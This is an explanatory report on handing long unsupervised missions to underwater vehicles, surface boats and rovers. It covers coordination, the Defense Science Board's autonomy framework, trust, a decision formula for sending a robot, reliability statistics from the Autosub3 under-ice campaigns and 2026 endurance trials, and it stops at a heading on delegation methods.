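# Delegating long missions to unsupervised robots: orders, handover, reporting and trust

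## What a delegated long mission is

A delegated long mission is a task that people hand over whole to a robot, which carries it out over days or weeks with little or no contact with them. Most of the robots that work this way are autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs), which swim without a tether or a pilot; uncrewed surface vessels (USVs), which are boats with nobody aboard; and planetary rovers. Delegation here means giving the robot both a task and the authority to choose, within stated limits, how to do it. People decide whether to send the robot and write its mission order (the full instruction, with goals, priorities, limits and rules for handling problems). During the mission they read the few messages that come back, but for most of that time they cannot steer the robot. Afterwards they work out what it did and what its findings are worth.

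Endurance varies a lot between machines. An underwater glider moves without a propeller. It sinks and rises by changing its buoyancy, and its wings turn that motion into slow forward travel. This takes so little power that gliders commonly stay out for weeks or months. Propeller-driven AUVs use more power, and many return within a day or two, though long-range models can stay out for weeks. USVs that draw energy from wind, waves or sun can remain at sea for months. Because they float, they can keep a satellite link open, so their owners can partly choose how long to leave them unsupervised. Rovers last for years, but their controllers send new plans every day or every few days, so a rover's mission is a series of short delegations.

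*Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes underwater missions that are growing longer and covering larger areas with less human supervision. Robots on these missions monitor the environment, inspect offshore structures, search for seabed resources and observe the ocean over long periods. The review also suggests that a three-week mission is harder than a one-day mission repeated, because problems in one part of the system spread to others. Murky water degrades the sensor data, which leads the planner to choose a bad route, which uses extra energy and makes the robot's estimate of its position worse. Over a long mission these effects add up. The review offers this as reasoning and not as a measured failure rate, but it fits a robot that nobody can correct until it next surfaces.

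This report uses an invented survey as its example throughout. A team sends an AUV to map a stretch of seabed for 21 days, or 504 hours. The vehicle surfaces once a day, when it can exchange messages with the team, and this planned period is called a contact window. During the survey its sonar picks up 1,000 contacts, which here means echoes that stand out from the seabed. The vehicle has to classify each one as, for example, a boulder, a wreck or a lost anchor. If the contacts are spread evenly, it classifies nearly 48 between one surfacing and the next, and no person has checked any of them. If it starts to go wrong just after a window, the team can't find out for about 24 hours, and may not find out then if the messages contain no sign of the mistake.

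### Taskable agents and remote presence

In *Telesystems*, a set of slides for her textbook on artificial intelligence in robotics, Murphy (2019) separates two uses of remote robots that look alike from outside. A taskable agent, the kind of robot sent on a delegated mission, receives a task, executes it without supervision and returns with information. In remote presence, a person and a robot share the task and the roles within it, and the robot's purpose is to give the person a presence in a place they cannot easily go.

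A pilot inspecting the legs of an oil platform with a tethered robot sits on a ship and watches the picture from the robot's camera. If the pilot sees a dark line on a weld, they can nudge the robot closer to find out whether it is a crack. Looking, judging and moving are so closely linked that it would be odd to ask whether the pilot or the robot found the crack. The AUV on the 21-day survey, by contrast, gets its task before it dives, and by the time anyone ashore hears about a given contact, the vehicle may be many kilometres away from it. The team can question the classification afterwards but could not have taken part in making it.

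The two uses also call for different improvements. For Murphy, teleoperation, or manual control from a distance, is the desired end state in remote presence. For a taskable agent it is a workaround, needed mostly because machines are still poor at interpreting sensor data about their surroundings. Better onboard perception would therefore let the survey team do less manual control, as it wants, while the platform inspector might reasonably want to keep steering by hand however good the robot became.

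One mission can contain both remote presence and autonomy. In traded control, a person and a robot take turns at separate parts of the job, and Murphy's phrase for the moment of change is "ok, you take it from here". In the 1990s, a Carnegie Mellon University vehicle steered itself nearly all the way from Pittsburgh to San Diego, with people taking over for tasks such as getting on and off the interstate. Murphy's later briefing, *Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems and HADR*, describes about 600 drone flights over the collapsed Champlain Towers South building in Surfside, Florida. The flights for live tactical views, structural forensics and public information were remote presence. Only the mapping flights were autonomous, and people still processed their data by hand.

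Unlike a driver, who can take the wheel again at a motorway exit, the team running a long survey cannot take over its AUV at hour 200 if a reading looks strange. Even a fast link does not guarantee that operators can save a vehicle. Murphy gives the example of DarkStar, an uncrewed aircraft whose signals took seven seconds to pass through a satellite relay. With that delay and a poor display, expert operators could not regain control in time to save it. On the survey, the delay can be as long as a day. The survey also stretches Thomas Sheridan's classic definition of supervisory control, in which a person gives directives now and then but receives information continually, because the team receives information only now and then.

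### Loose coupling and the three needs of coordination

The inspection and the survey differ in distance and in how much each party depends, moment by moment, on what the other is doing. Fong (2018), in *Human-robot teaming*, slides by the chief roboticist of NASA's Ames Research Center, illustrates the two extremes of this dependence with household examples. Two people pushing a sofa together are tightly coupled because each depends on the other's actions. If one stops or turns, the sofa jams. People who split up to search for something are loosely coupled. They do complementary things towards a shared goal, and once they have agreed who looks where, they can search independently.

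NASA has tried the loose kind with geologists. At Haughton Crater, an impact structure 20 kilometres wide on uninhabited Devon Island in the Canadian Arctic, a crew mapped the rocks and surveyed buried ice with ground-penetrating radar. After the crew finished, a robot went over the ground. Fong reports that the robot confirmed the geologists' map in several places, added detail where the crew had only looked from a distance, and measured the average depth of the ice layer. The crew and robot never had to synchronize their work, but the robot's plan depended on the crew's map, and the final map depended on the robot's work.

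The word "loose" can obscure that last point. *Coactive Design*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, borrows more precise terms from organisation theory. Dependence is "pooled" when each party contributes a separate part to a whole, which makes few demands on them. It is "sequential", and much stronger, when one party needs the other's output before it can act. During the survey's 504 hours, the dependence is close to pooled, since the team can do other work and the vehicle does not wait for them. It becomes sequential when the vehicle comes home, because nobody can revise the chart without its results.

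In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004), Klein, Feltovich and colleagues studied relay races, motorway driving, football coaching and other activities, and identified three requirements for parties who depend on each other to stay coordinated. Fong's slides list the same three.

Common ground is the shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that bear on the work. The idea comes from the study of conversation. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) compare talking to playing a piano duet, in which the players must agree on the piece and also keep adjusting to each other's tempo and loudness. Klein and colleagues also see common ground mainly as a process, in which people test, update and repair what they share as they work. Interpredictability is each party's ability to foresee fairly well what the others will do. Directability is one party's ability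 to change what another is doing when conditions or priorities change.

Loose coupling combined with a long silence weakens all three, though not equally, and directability weakens first. Searchers with radios can redirect each other at any moment, but the survey team can do so only once a day, so a new priority that arises an hour after the communication window has to wait 23 hours.

The team and the vehicle lose only part of their common ground during a dive. Klein and colleagues divide common ground into what the parties bring with them, the events they have been through together, and the present state of the work. What the parties bring (the order, the charts, the team's knowledge of how the vehicle behaves) survives the dive. Their understanding of the other two diverges from the first hour, because the vehicle goes through events the team doesn't know about, and they can update and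 repair it only during the communication window.

Interpredictability holds up best, at least early on, because people can build much of it beforehand. If both sides follow the same plan, even the absence of a signal carries information. For example, if the order requires the vehicle to surface at once when it detects a leak, an afternoon without a signal is weak evidence that there is no leak. The evidence is weak because a vehicle that has sunk is also silent. Interpredictability depends on common ground, so it weakens as common ground does. By day 15, the team is predicting the vehicle's behaviour from a picture of battery, currents and seabed that is up to a day old and was incomplete to begin with.

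Klein and colleagues would raise a harder objection, that this may not be joint work at all. They argue that army units that set out on related missions to a common schedule, with no further interaction, work in parallel because neither influences what the other does. By that test, the AUV and its team work in parallel for nearly all of the 21 days. This description seems right but incomplete, because joint activity, on the same account, runs in phases, each with an entry, a body and an exit. The team and vehicle do shape each other's actions during the writing of the order, the daily windows and the return, and the quality of the silent stretches depends on these phases.

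The exchanges at the start and end of a mission also have to include progress news, which is easy to undervalue. In a pilot study by Johnson and colleagues, teams drawn from twelve people fetched coloured blocks in a set order from rooms in a simulated building, and each player could see only the room they were in. About 60 per cent of what the players said to each other was progress reports and news about where blocks were, though in most cases the task could have gone ahead without it. The players were all human and could talk freely, and the researchers call the result too early to be conclusive. Their design method is also meant for people and machines that interact closely and continuously, not for a robot that is away for three weeks. But they cite field experience with a remote rover that supports the same point. As the rover's autonomy increased, transparency (whether people could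 tell what it was doing and why) became the biggest problem.

### The Defense Science Board's framework

Coordination theory explains what a silent mission strains, but not which jobs a team should give to the vehicle. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) provides a framework for deciding that. Murphy co-chaired the task force that wrote the study for the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice.

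The task force began by rejecting "levels of autonomy" as a basis for planning development. The levels form a scale from full manual control to a machine that needs nobody. Sheridan had devised the scale to describe how a person and a machine were interacting at a given time during a mission. Military planners had been spending heavily on it and using its levels as development targets for their programmes, and the Board held that it was unsuited to that purpose.

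Its main argument is that a mission consists of many functions, several of them running at once, and that each can have its own division of labour between person and computer. At hour 200, for example, the survey vehicle holds its depth without human input, follows survey lines that people drew, and lists doubtful sonar contacts for people to settle at the next window. The vehicle therefore has no single level of autonomy. The Board writes that "there are no fully autonomous systems just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers", and adds that the ladder focuses attention on the computer when the result depends on person and computer together. It blames this focus for brittle designs, for gaps that extra staff then have to fill, and for commanders' fears of machines out of control.

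Johnson and colleagues point out that the ladder also blurs two meanings of "autonomy" by putting them on a single scale. Self-sufficiency is whether the machine can do the job without help, and self-directedness is whether anyone has given it the freedom to do so. Delegation depends on keeping the two separate. The AUV may be able to abandon a survey line and circle an interesting wreck for two days, but the mission order should specify whether it is allowed to.

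In place of levels, the Board offers three ways of looking at a design. The first is by echelon, meaning the rank at which somebody would normally do the thinking. The Board lists the mental work ("cognitive functions") at each of three echelons, and any item on the list can go to a person, to a computer or to both. Applied to the invented survey, the division might look like this:

| Echelon | Functions in the Board's framework | On the 21-day survey |
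|---|---|---|
| Vehicle (pilot, sensor operator) | Moving the vehicle, running sensors, communicating, monitoring status | The vehicle does all of this from dive to recovery |
| Section (team leader) | Planning and replanning the mission, coordinating several vehicles | The team plans; the vehicle replans between windows, within limits |
| Mission (commander and staff) | Assessing the whole situation, deciding among plans, managing contingencies | The team does this before the dive and at the windows; fixed rules stand in for it otherwise |

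The bottom row shows the biggest difference between a long silent mission and the cases the Board had in mind. With a live link, a commander can deal with the unexpected when it happens. The survey team has to do much of that work before the dive by writing contingency rules, which are instructions for a foreseen failure or change, such as a low battery or a lost link. The Board found that most autonomy at the time was at the vehicle echelon, in steering and sensor pointing. A machine that is good only at those tasks can travel for three weeks, but it will not cope well if the plan no longer fits the situation on day four.

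The second way to look at a mission is by its timeline, which has three phases. In the initiation phase, people and software plan the route and contingencies and specify the machine's authority and the bounds on its actions. The diagram in Murphy's briefing labels this phase "Plan, including delegation and bounds". Implementation is the steady running of the mission, during which software can watch for failed actions and for parts of the plan that events have made obsolete. In the termination phase, the machine returns, and software can start sorting the data on the way home. The Board observed that designers had put most of their effort into the untroubled stretches of implementation, such as following a planned track. That is the wrong focus for the survey, because authority and bounds set badly before the dive stay wrong until at least the first window, and perhaps longer.

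Finally, the Board describes five trade-offs that designers make in any system, knowingly or not. Two of them matter a great deal during a long absence. A system tuned to perform best in expected conditions tends to be brittle in unexpected ones. And a system that saves computing effort by not checking its plan's assumptions may keep following the plan after it no longer fits the situation. For the second problem, the Board proposes software that can use intent, the purpose behind an order, to detect when a plan no longer serves that purpose.

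A third trade-off, between the close view and the wide view, concerns what happens to the findings. The Predator, a remotely piloted aircraft, produced so much data that the number of analysts had to rise by 30 per cent, yet only 5 per cent of what it collected reached soldiers on foot. Murphy similarly remarks that the hard part at Surfside was preparing the data quickly enough to share, rather than flying. A survey team will have the same problem if it plans for 504 hours of swimming but not for who will review 1,000 classifications.

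The Board calls its framework a candidate and a point of departure, and supports it with cases and expert judgement, not with trials comparing teams that used it with teams that did not. The cases come mostly from the air and the ground, where links were usually good. The rejection of levels is better supported, since a single vehicle doing three things at three degrees of independence is enough to justify it. Murphy's slides describe the taskable agent as designed to replace a human, which is mostly compatible with the Board's view that the value of these systems lies in extending people and not in replacing them directly. The AUV replaces a crew on the water for three weeks, but not the people who wanted the survey, set its limits and must decide what to believe when it is over.

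### Trust, reliance and adoption

Those people have to let the vehicle go, and what they need to do so is usually called trust. The word covers several different things, and confusing them causes practical problems. The standard definition comes from *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review in the journal *Human Factors*, which defines trust as a person's attitude that some agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose if it goes badly. The team would hardly need trust if they could watch the AUV throughout and pull it out at will, or if losing it didn't matter. Lee and See add that trust can take the place of supervision where direct observation is impractical, as it is during the survey.

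Earlier writers had defined trust variously as a belief, an attitude, an intention or an act. Lee and See arrange these in a sequence. What people believe about a machine shapes their attitude to it, the attitude shapes what they intend to do, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow. In this sequence, trust is the attitude, and reliance is the observable act of leaving a task to the robot. For unsupervised robots, it is convenient to describe trust as a person's willingness to depend on a machine that could fail and that nobody can fully watch. This is closer to the much-cited definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which Lee and See would class as an intention. The difference between attitude and intention matters little here, as long as neither is confused with the act of relying.

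Trust affects how much people rely on a machine, but so do workload, confidence in their own skill, lack of time and the effort of setting the machine up. An operator who distrusts the AUV may still send it because the ship that would have done the survey is in dock. Another may trust it fully but keep it on deck because preparing it would take longer than the job is worth. The number of launches is therefore a poor measure of operators' trust. Reliance can also be partial, as when a team lets the vehicle steer but makes the doubtful classifications itself.

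Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do in the conditions at hand. Trust that exceeds this is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Lee and See give cases of both failures. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Trust should also be specific to a function. The AUV may deserve nearly complete trust for holding depth but much less for telling boulders from wreckage on a stony bottom, so a single level of trust in the robot would be wrong for one task or the other.

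Adoption is an organisation's regular use of the robot for real work, beyond trials. Budgets, purchasing rules, staffing and the usefulness of the results can all affect it. Lee and See's model ends with a person relying on a machine in a given task, but a navy or survey company may have many such people and never use the machine routinely. The Defense Science Board names operators' lack of trust among the barriers to wider use. That claim needs evidence about organisations as well as attitudes.

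## Deciding whether the robot can be sent

Whatever its operators feel about the robot, someone has to decide whether to send it on a particular mission, in particular waters, when nobody can correct it for a day at a time. The alternative is the next best way of doing the job, and a short formula sets out what the choice depends on.

### The sending rule

Let V be the value of a successful mission and L the loss if it fails, which includes the vehicle, the wasted season and any harm done. C is the running cost, which the team pays either way. A is the net value of the best alternative, such as hiring a survey ship. If the chance of success is p, then sending the robot is worth pV − (1 − p)L − C on average. The team should send it when this comes to more than A, which happens when

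p > (A + L + C) / (V + L)

Suppose that for the invented survey V = 10, L = 5, C = 1 and A = 3, all in the same unit of money. The threshold is 9/15, or 0.6, so the team should send the vehicle if its chance of success is above 60 per cent.

Changing the figures shows how much the threshold depends on things other than the robot. With no ship for hire and nothing else worth doing, A is zero and the threshold drops to 0.4, so people who disagree about whether the robot is reliable enough may actually disagree about whether a ship is available in June. If the group owns only one AUV and losing it would cost 20, the threshold rises to 0.8. When A + C is greater than V, the threshold exceeds 1, and even a vehicle that never failed would be the wrong choice.

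The formula allows only success and failure, but a survey can also end with two-thirds of its lines complete, or with a complete chart that is wrong. A planner can account for these cases by giving every outcome its own probability and value and adding up the products. A wrong chart is easier to forget than a sunk vehicle, and it could cost more if somebody lays a cable based on it. The formula also assumes that losses average out over many missions. They do not for a group with one vehicle, so such a group can set L well above the replacement price.

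### What a clean trial proves

The usual evidence for p is a trial in which nothing went wrong. Suppose the vehicle fails at a constant average rate of λ failures an hour, where a failure is anything that would end the mission. The chance of getting through T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would make this chance less than 5 per cent. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/T, so T failure-free hours show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/T.

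For a clean run of 192 hours, or eight days, the bound is one failure in every 64 hours. A vehicle that failed this often would complete a 504-hour mission about once in 2,600 attempts. The real vehicle is probably far better, but the trial cannot rule out this failure rate. To show a 90 per cent chance of completing the mission, the team needs to lower the bound to one failure in about 4,800 hours. That takes about 14,300 failure-free hours, equivalent to 29 full missions in a row or more than a year and a half under water. Even meeting the survey's modest threshold of 0.6 would take nearly 3,000 failure-free hours, or six missions.

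These figures are guarantees, though, and the sending rule does not strictly need one. It works with the best estimate of p, which can be well above the guaranteed minimum. If the team begins by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after T clean hours the average chance of completing 504 more is T/(T + 504). The two calculations give very different answers:

| Failure-free hours | Chance of completing 504 hours, guaranteed at 95% confidence | Average chance, starting with no opinion about the failure rate |
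|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.04% | 28% |
| 504 | 5% | 50% |
| 756 | 14% | 60% |
| 2,960 | 60% | 85% |
| 14,300 | 90% | 97% |

On the second calculation, clean running for one and a half times the mission's length is enough to reach 0.6. A team that can absorb a loss may reasonably use that column, but the result depends heavily on the starting assumption. Treating all failure rates as equally likely gives a lot of weight to very unreliable vehicles, and an engineer who has seen the parts tested would start from a more favorable assumption. Eight clean days fall short of the threshold in both columns, so a team with only that trial needs other evidence.

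### When the failure rate changes

This arithmetic assumes that hour 400 is as dangerous as hour 4. The record of Autosub3, a 6.7-metre AUV designed and operated by the National Oceanography Centre in Southampton, shows that this assumption can be badly wrong. In *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, Brito and Griffiths (2009) counted 67 faults in 2,184 kilometres of running, or one every 5.4 hours on average. At that rate, the invented survey would have about 93 faults. But most of Autosub3's faults were survivable, and the engineers had been testing the vehicle hard to find them, so the number of faults is a poor guide to the number of missions that would be lost.

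To estimate losses, Brito and Griffiths fitted a Weibull curve, a standard survival model in which a "shape" number describes how risk changes during a mission. Risk stays constant if the shape is 1, grows if it is above 1, as it does with wear, and shrinks if it is below 1. For Autosub3 under an ice shelf the shape was 0.57, so risk was highest soon after the start of a mission. In an earlier version of the estimate, the chance of survival fell by about 10 percentage points over the first 30 kilometres and by only 2 over the next 70. If the invented AUV behaves in the same way, 3,000 hours of short trips are different evidence from 3,000 hours of full-length missions, because the short trips include many more risky starts and none of the later hours of a long mission.

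Some faults appear only late in a mission. On one Autosub3 mission, a stern control surface jammed after two days and 20 hours because its motor unit had flooded. A two-day trial would have ended before the jam. Fouling takes even longer to develop. *Success at Sea* (Hagen, 2025) reports that after the US Navy's solar-powered boat Lightfish crossed the Atlantic in 2025, its team had to scrape off dozens of barnacles. Similar growth on an underwater vehicle could add drag and use up energy reserved for the last lines of the survey.

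The same fault can have different consequences in new waters. An AUV that loses power in open water may float until somebody collects it, but one that loses power under an ice shelf is probably lost. Brito and Griffiths asked outside specialists how likely each fault was to lead to the loss of the vehicle. Each specialist's average across the faults was between 0.2 and 7 per cent for open water and between 7 and 39 per cent under an ice shelf.

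Component data can fill some of the gap. A workshop can run ten actuators at once for 1,430 hours and collect 14,300 hours of test data in two months. Multiplying the reliabilities of the parts then gives an estimate for the whole vehicle. If ten essential parts each have a 99 per cent chance of lasting the mission, and fail independently, the vehicle has about a 90 per cent chance. But many faults arise when the parts are put together. Before one Autosub3 dive, engineers found a weak rudder actuator and replaced it with one of a new design. On its first use the replacement overheated and seized, and the vehicle spent most of the mission circling at depth. The fault log lists a current limit set ten times too high, and wiring that the team had tied tightly to the motor case and covered with tape. Bench tests of the actuator alone would not have revealed either fault.

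### Autosub under the ice

The Southampton group kept such careful records because it had lost its previous vehicle, Autosub2. In February 2005 the vehicle disappeared beneath 250 metres of ice, about 15 kilometres in from the edge of the Fimbulisen ice shelf in Antarctica. According to Griffiths and Trembanis (2007), the inquiry into the loss recommended a risk process suited to AUV groups and a reliability analysis before any future campaign. The group applied both to its next big proposal, to send Autosub3 under the floating part of Pine Island Glacier in 2009 to find out how warm sea water gets in and melts it.

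The process divides the decision between three parties. The vehicle's responsible owner, in this case the centre's director, sets the highest acceptable probability of loss, taking into account the costs of the vehicle, its operation and its replacement. The lead scientist lists the missions they want, and the engineers estimate the probability of losing the vehicle on them. If the estimate is below the owner's limit, the missions go ahead. If it is above, the scientist and engineers have to reduce the risk or drop missions.

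There had been too few under-ice missions to estimate the risk by counting losses, so the engineers relied on expert judgement. Eight outside specialists, with between 18 months and 20 years of experience, read a description of each fault from earlier missions and estimated the probability that it would have led to the loss of the robot in open water, in coastal water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. Their estimates differed widely, and averaging them all would have hidden this, so Brito and Griffiths separated the optimists from the pessimists and ran the whole calculation once for each group.

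They then turned the judgements into a survival curve by adapting the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method that medical researchers use to track how many patients are still alive over time. In the ordinary version the curve steps down at each death. In the adapted version it steps down at each fault, by an amount proportional to the probability of loss that the experts gave:

S(r) = ∏ (1 − P(eᵢ)/nᵢ)

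Here S(r) is the chance of surviving r kilometres, the product runs over all faults that occurred before that distance, and P(eᵢ) is the judged probability that fault i leads to loss. In the standard method, nᵢ is the number still going at that point. A fault that experts thought 98 per cent likely to be fatal, such as a loose line winding round the propulsion motor, counts as almost a whole loss even though Autosub3 survived it.

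The first results ruled the campaign out. Every set of missions was well over the director's limit, even for the optimists. (Fast ice is sea ice attached to the shore or to the front of a glacier.)

| Set of missions | Loss risk the director would accept | Estimated loss risk, optimists to pessimists | Monitored distance needed to meet the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, clear water in front of the glacier | 10% | 26–56% | 28 km |
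| Minimum, fast ice in front | 17% | 40–81% | 33 km |
| Desirable, clear water | 20% | 53–86% | 43 km |
| Desirable, fast ice | 23% | 64–96% | 48 km |

The director would accept more risk for the fuller scientific programme, as the sending rule implies, because a larger V lowers the threshold.

Two changes brought the estimates under the limits. The engineers redesigned an actuator that had failed on an earlier mission and removed that mission's faults from the data. They also added a monitored distance, which the vehicle had to complete under observation before it went under the ice. Because Autosub3's risk was concentrated at the start, the monitored distance removed much of that risk and added only a few hours. It would do little for a vehicle whose main risk was wear.

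The first change, deleting the old faults, is more questionable because it assumes that the repair works and brings no new faults. A new part can fail on its first dive, as the seized rudder actuator did. The calculation also counted ten short test runs as fault-free before they had taken place.

At Pine Island the vehicle completed three missions under the ice, each lasting 18 to 21 hours. On the fourth, its collision avoidance failed 55 kilometres in. It struck the ice and damaged its nose, but returned to the meeting point on its own. It also brought back the data behind the campaign's main discovery, a ridge about 300 metres high across a seabed that the planners had assumed was fairly flat. The lead scientist wanted two more missions to map the ridge.

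Three of the centre's own experts judged that a collision like that had a 58 per cent chance of ending in loss. The engineers added this to the model and calculated a risk of loss of about 5 per cent for each new mission, or 9 per cent for the pair, with 48 kilometres of monitoring. The director approved both missions, and they succeeded after a short test dive. The published curve reproduces the 5 per cent if the 48 monitored kilometres count towards the 100 planned under the ice. If the full 100 came afterwards, it gives about 8 per cent for each mission and 15 per cent for the pair. The risk for the pair would still be under the 20 per cent limit for the desirable programme as a whole, but by a much smaller margin.

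Autosub3's safe return does little to confirm any of these numbers, since a vehicle with a 40 per cent risk of loss would also return more often than not. Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010), in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, acknowledge that such assessments rest on subjective judgement as much as on statistics. Loh, Brito and colleagues (2019), in *A Fuzzy‐Based Risk Assessment Framework for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Under‐Ice Missions*, later handle that judgement with fuzzy logic, which works with graded descriptions such as "fairly likely", and try it on one planned mission. The better argument for the Southampton method is that it stopped the first plan, identified the faults worth fixing, and gave the director a firmer basis for deciding than the mood on the ship when the vehicle came back with a broken nose. However, it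 covers only loss of the vehicle, so the chance of getting useful data needs a separate estimate.

### The endurance demonstrations of 2026

Public announcements of long robot missions usually lead with the duration, which does not show how much people supervised the robot or whether it brought back anything useful.

The most publicised run of 2026 was by the US Navy's T38 Devil Ray, a 38-foot twin-hulled boat. MARTAC (2026), its builder, announced on 5 May that the boat had completed 192 hours off California, up to 400 nautical miles from shore. It averaged just over 4 knots and, for two days, ran on one engine at a time to save fuel. The company says conditions averaged Sea State 3, a slight sea, with spells of Sea State 5 and waves of up to 10 feet. Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026) also reports that the boat had no crew, chase boat or escort.

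MARTAC, the boat's builder, calls the mission completely autonomous. Spencer Holloway, the Navy official in charge of the programme, called it "remote supervisory control" in GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy Mission Shows Promise of Autonomous Boats for Pacific Ops*. The two descriptions can both be true, since a boat can steer itself round other ships, as this one did, while people watch from shore and stay ready to step in. Holloway said that speed, heading and engine temperatures stayed stable, but he did not report how often people stepped in, how long the communication restrictions lasted, or what faults occurred. MARTAC says that data collection continued throughout, but this does not show that anyone could use the data.

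Holloway also argued, rightly, that short, scripted demonstrations are not enough to understand autonomy, because behaviour over time, far from shore and among real traffic matters too. Eight days in rough open water without an escort is better evidence than an afternoon in a harbour. But it was a single run by a boat with a radio link, so the team planning a 21-day underwater survey can learn very little from it about their own vehicle. Fuel also limits the T38. In August the Navy used the same boat to test a towed refuelling device, and Seapower's *Naval Warfare Center Showcases Unmanned Refueling at Sea* (2026) quotes Holloway on the coverage lost whenever a vessel has to return to port.

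The evidence for very large underwater vehicles is thinner. In March 2026 the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, chose Anduril to develop an extra-large AUV. Fletcher (2026) reports in *US Navy partners with Anduril to develop XL underwater vessel* that the choice followed what the company described as the longest demonstration yet by a vehicle of this class. Fletcher does not say how long the demonstration was or describe its conditions, but reports that Anduril was to run another extended demonstration within four months of the contract.

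SOFX's *Anduril’s Dive-XL Autonomous Submarine Achieves 100-Hour Single Voyage Milestone* (2024) reports that an earlier Dive-XL voyage off California lasted 100 hours. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Autonomous Undersea Vehicle Completes 100-Hour Demonstration* presented it as a step towards a fully submerged voyage of 1,000 nautical miles, planned for the first half of 2025. After the 2026 selection, the Australian site EX2 still listed that distance as an aim.

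Baird Maritime's *US Navy and DIU select American firm for XLUUV project* repeats a larger total from Anduril of 6,752 mission hours and 42,355 kilometres across the company's undersea vehicles. This total pools different vehicles and comes without a failure count, so it can't be used to estimate the chance of completing 504 hours. If all the hours came from one design and included no mission-ending failure, the 3/T bound would put that chance at about 80 per cent or higher. With three such failures, the lower bound would fall below 60 per cent. The distance and hours imply an average speed of about 6.3 kilometres an hour. At that speed, the 1,000-mile voyage would take about 12 days, a little over half the length of the invented survey.

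Other missions show that endurance, independence and useful results do not always occur together. Lightfish was at sea for 62 days on its way from South Carolina to Portugal, according to NIWC Atlantic (2026), the Navy centre that ran the crossing. That is three times as long as the survey. But engineers and staff on naval watch floors followed it through cameras and live telemetry, and Hagen describes command passing between fleets at least twice a day. One officer involved told her that "people tend to underestimate just how manned unmanned operations are".

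In June 2026 the British boat PIONEER spent more than 100 hours off Plymouth, streaming seabed survey data ashore. MarineLink's *ACUA Ocean USV Collects 100 Hours of Continuous Multi-Domain Data* (2026) reports that people controlled it remotely throughout, so it showed endurance and useful results but no delegation. Autosub3 worked independently under a glacier, where nobody could have fetched it, and discovered an unknown ridge, but its missions lasted only about a day. The 21-day survey needs endurance, independence and usable results in the same mission.

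### Testing choices that nobody can list

Hours at sea test a robot's motors and seals reasonably well, but they test its decisions less well, because the next mission will present choices that the last one didn't. Freed, Bonasso and colleagues explain the problem in *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems* by comparing two ways of commanding a spacecraft. A traditional command sequence turns a thruster on at a stated moment and off 2.3 seconds later, and an engineer can check it line by line. A goal-based command states what the craft should achieve, such as keeping a camera pointed at a target, and leaves the software to work out the actions. The software can then cope with drift that nobody predicted, but testers can no longer list everything it might do. On the invented survey, even one yes-or-no choice at each of a day's 48 contacts allows about 280 trillion different sequences of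 choices.

Some of the worst errors also depend on timing. In a deadlock, two parts of a program that run at once each wait for the other, so both stop. This may happen only when events fall in a rare order. Researchers found several timing errors that ordinary testing had missed in NASA's Remote Agent, which controlled part of the Deep Space One probe for a trial period. They used model checking, in which a tool works through every state a model of the software can reach, but they modeled only one part of the software. A timing error in a part they had not examined then caused a deadlock in flight. A follow-up study concluded that better-automated tools would very likely have caught it before launch.

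Freed and colleagues also describe a controlled experiment on the software of K9, a NASA research rover, which compared conventional testing with model checking, static analysis and runtime analysis. Static analysis examines the code without running it, and runtime analysis tracks the order of events while the program runs. All three analytical methods did better than conventional testing, especially at finding timing errors. The researchers then used model checking to generate every possible plan up to a certain size, and runtime analysis to check whether the rover's software followed a set of written rules when carrying out each plan.

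That approach makes the problem manageable because it replaces a list of correct responses with a much shorter list of things that must always or never happen. For the survey AUV, the rules might be never to go below a certain depth, always to keep enough charge to surface, and never to leave the survey area. A simulator can run thousands of 504-hour missions with random currents and breakdowns and flag every run that breaks a rule. The limit on plan size is a weakness, though, because a three-week mission produces plans far too long for any exhaustive search to cover.

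A simulator also depends on its builders' assumptions about the world. One based on the original assumptions about Pine Island would have had a nearly flat seabed, and Autosub3 could have crossed it a thousand times without meeting the ridge. Simulated hours therefore can't count as hours at sea in the 3/T bound. The vehicle's stored knowledge of its own equipment has much the same weakness, and Freed and colleagues recommend keeping it separate from the general reasoning software so that specialists can read and criticise it. Whether the vehicle can tell a wreck from a boulder depends on the sonar and the seabed, so the team can test this only by sending it over objects they have already identified.

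Some situations will be new, however good the tests are. The Defense Science Board (2016) called for new methods of test and evaluation, and for systems whose reliability can also be checked during use, by people or machines. During the survey's silent days, the vehicle must do this checking itself. For example, it might detect that its sonar picture has become much noisier than anything in its tests, and a contingency rule would then determine what it does.

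Freed and colleagues think that a long history of use, preferably by many different users, may be the best source of trust in complex software. But people have to use the software before it has that history. Space agencies have dealt with this by first using new software when a failure would do little harm. Engineers had meant the Remote Agent to run Deep Space One for its whole mission, but it received only partial control, for two weeks in a non-critical period. Another experimental system went aboard the satellite Earth Observing 1 only after the satellite had finished its planned work. These choices made L small in the sending rule. If the survey's L and A were both zero, its threshold would fall from 0.6 to 0.1.

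The survey team can do something similar in stages, starting with a day near a support boat, then four days in sheltered water, then a week over ground that a ship has already charted, with some known objects on the bottom. Four days would have been long enough to catch a fault like Autosub3's flooded actuator. The week would test the robot's classifications as well as its machinery. The team would then have 288 hours of its own to add to the table, though none from the third week of a mission.

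## Writing the mission order

Once the team has decided to send the vehicle, it must write an order the vehicle can follow for three weeks. The team can't specify every movement, because nobody knows yet what the currents will do or where the wrecks lie, but "map the seabed" alone would leave too much to the machine. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* sets out five methods that a supervisor can combine, and gives the subordinate a specific duty under each. Miller had military vehicles in mind, but the methods suit any machine with some authority over how it carries out a task.

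### Five methods of delegation

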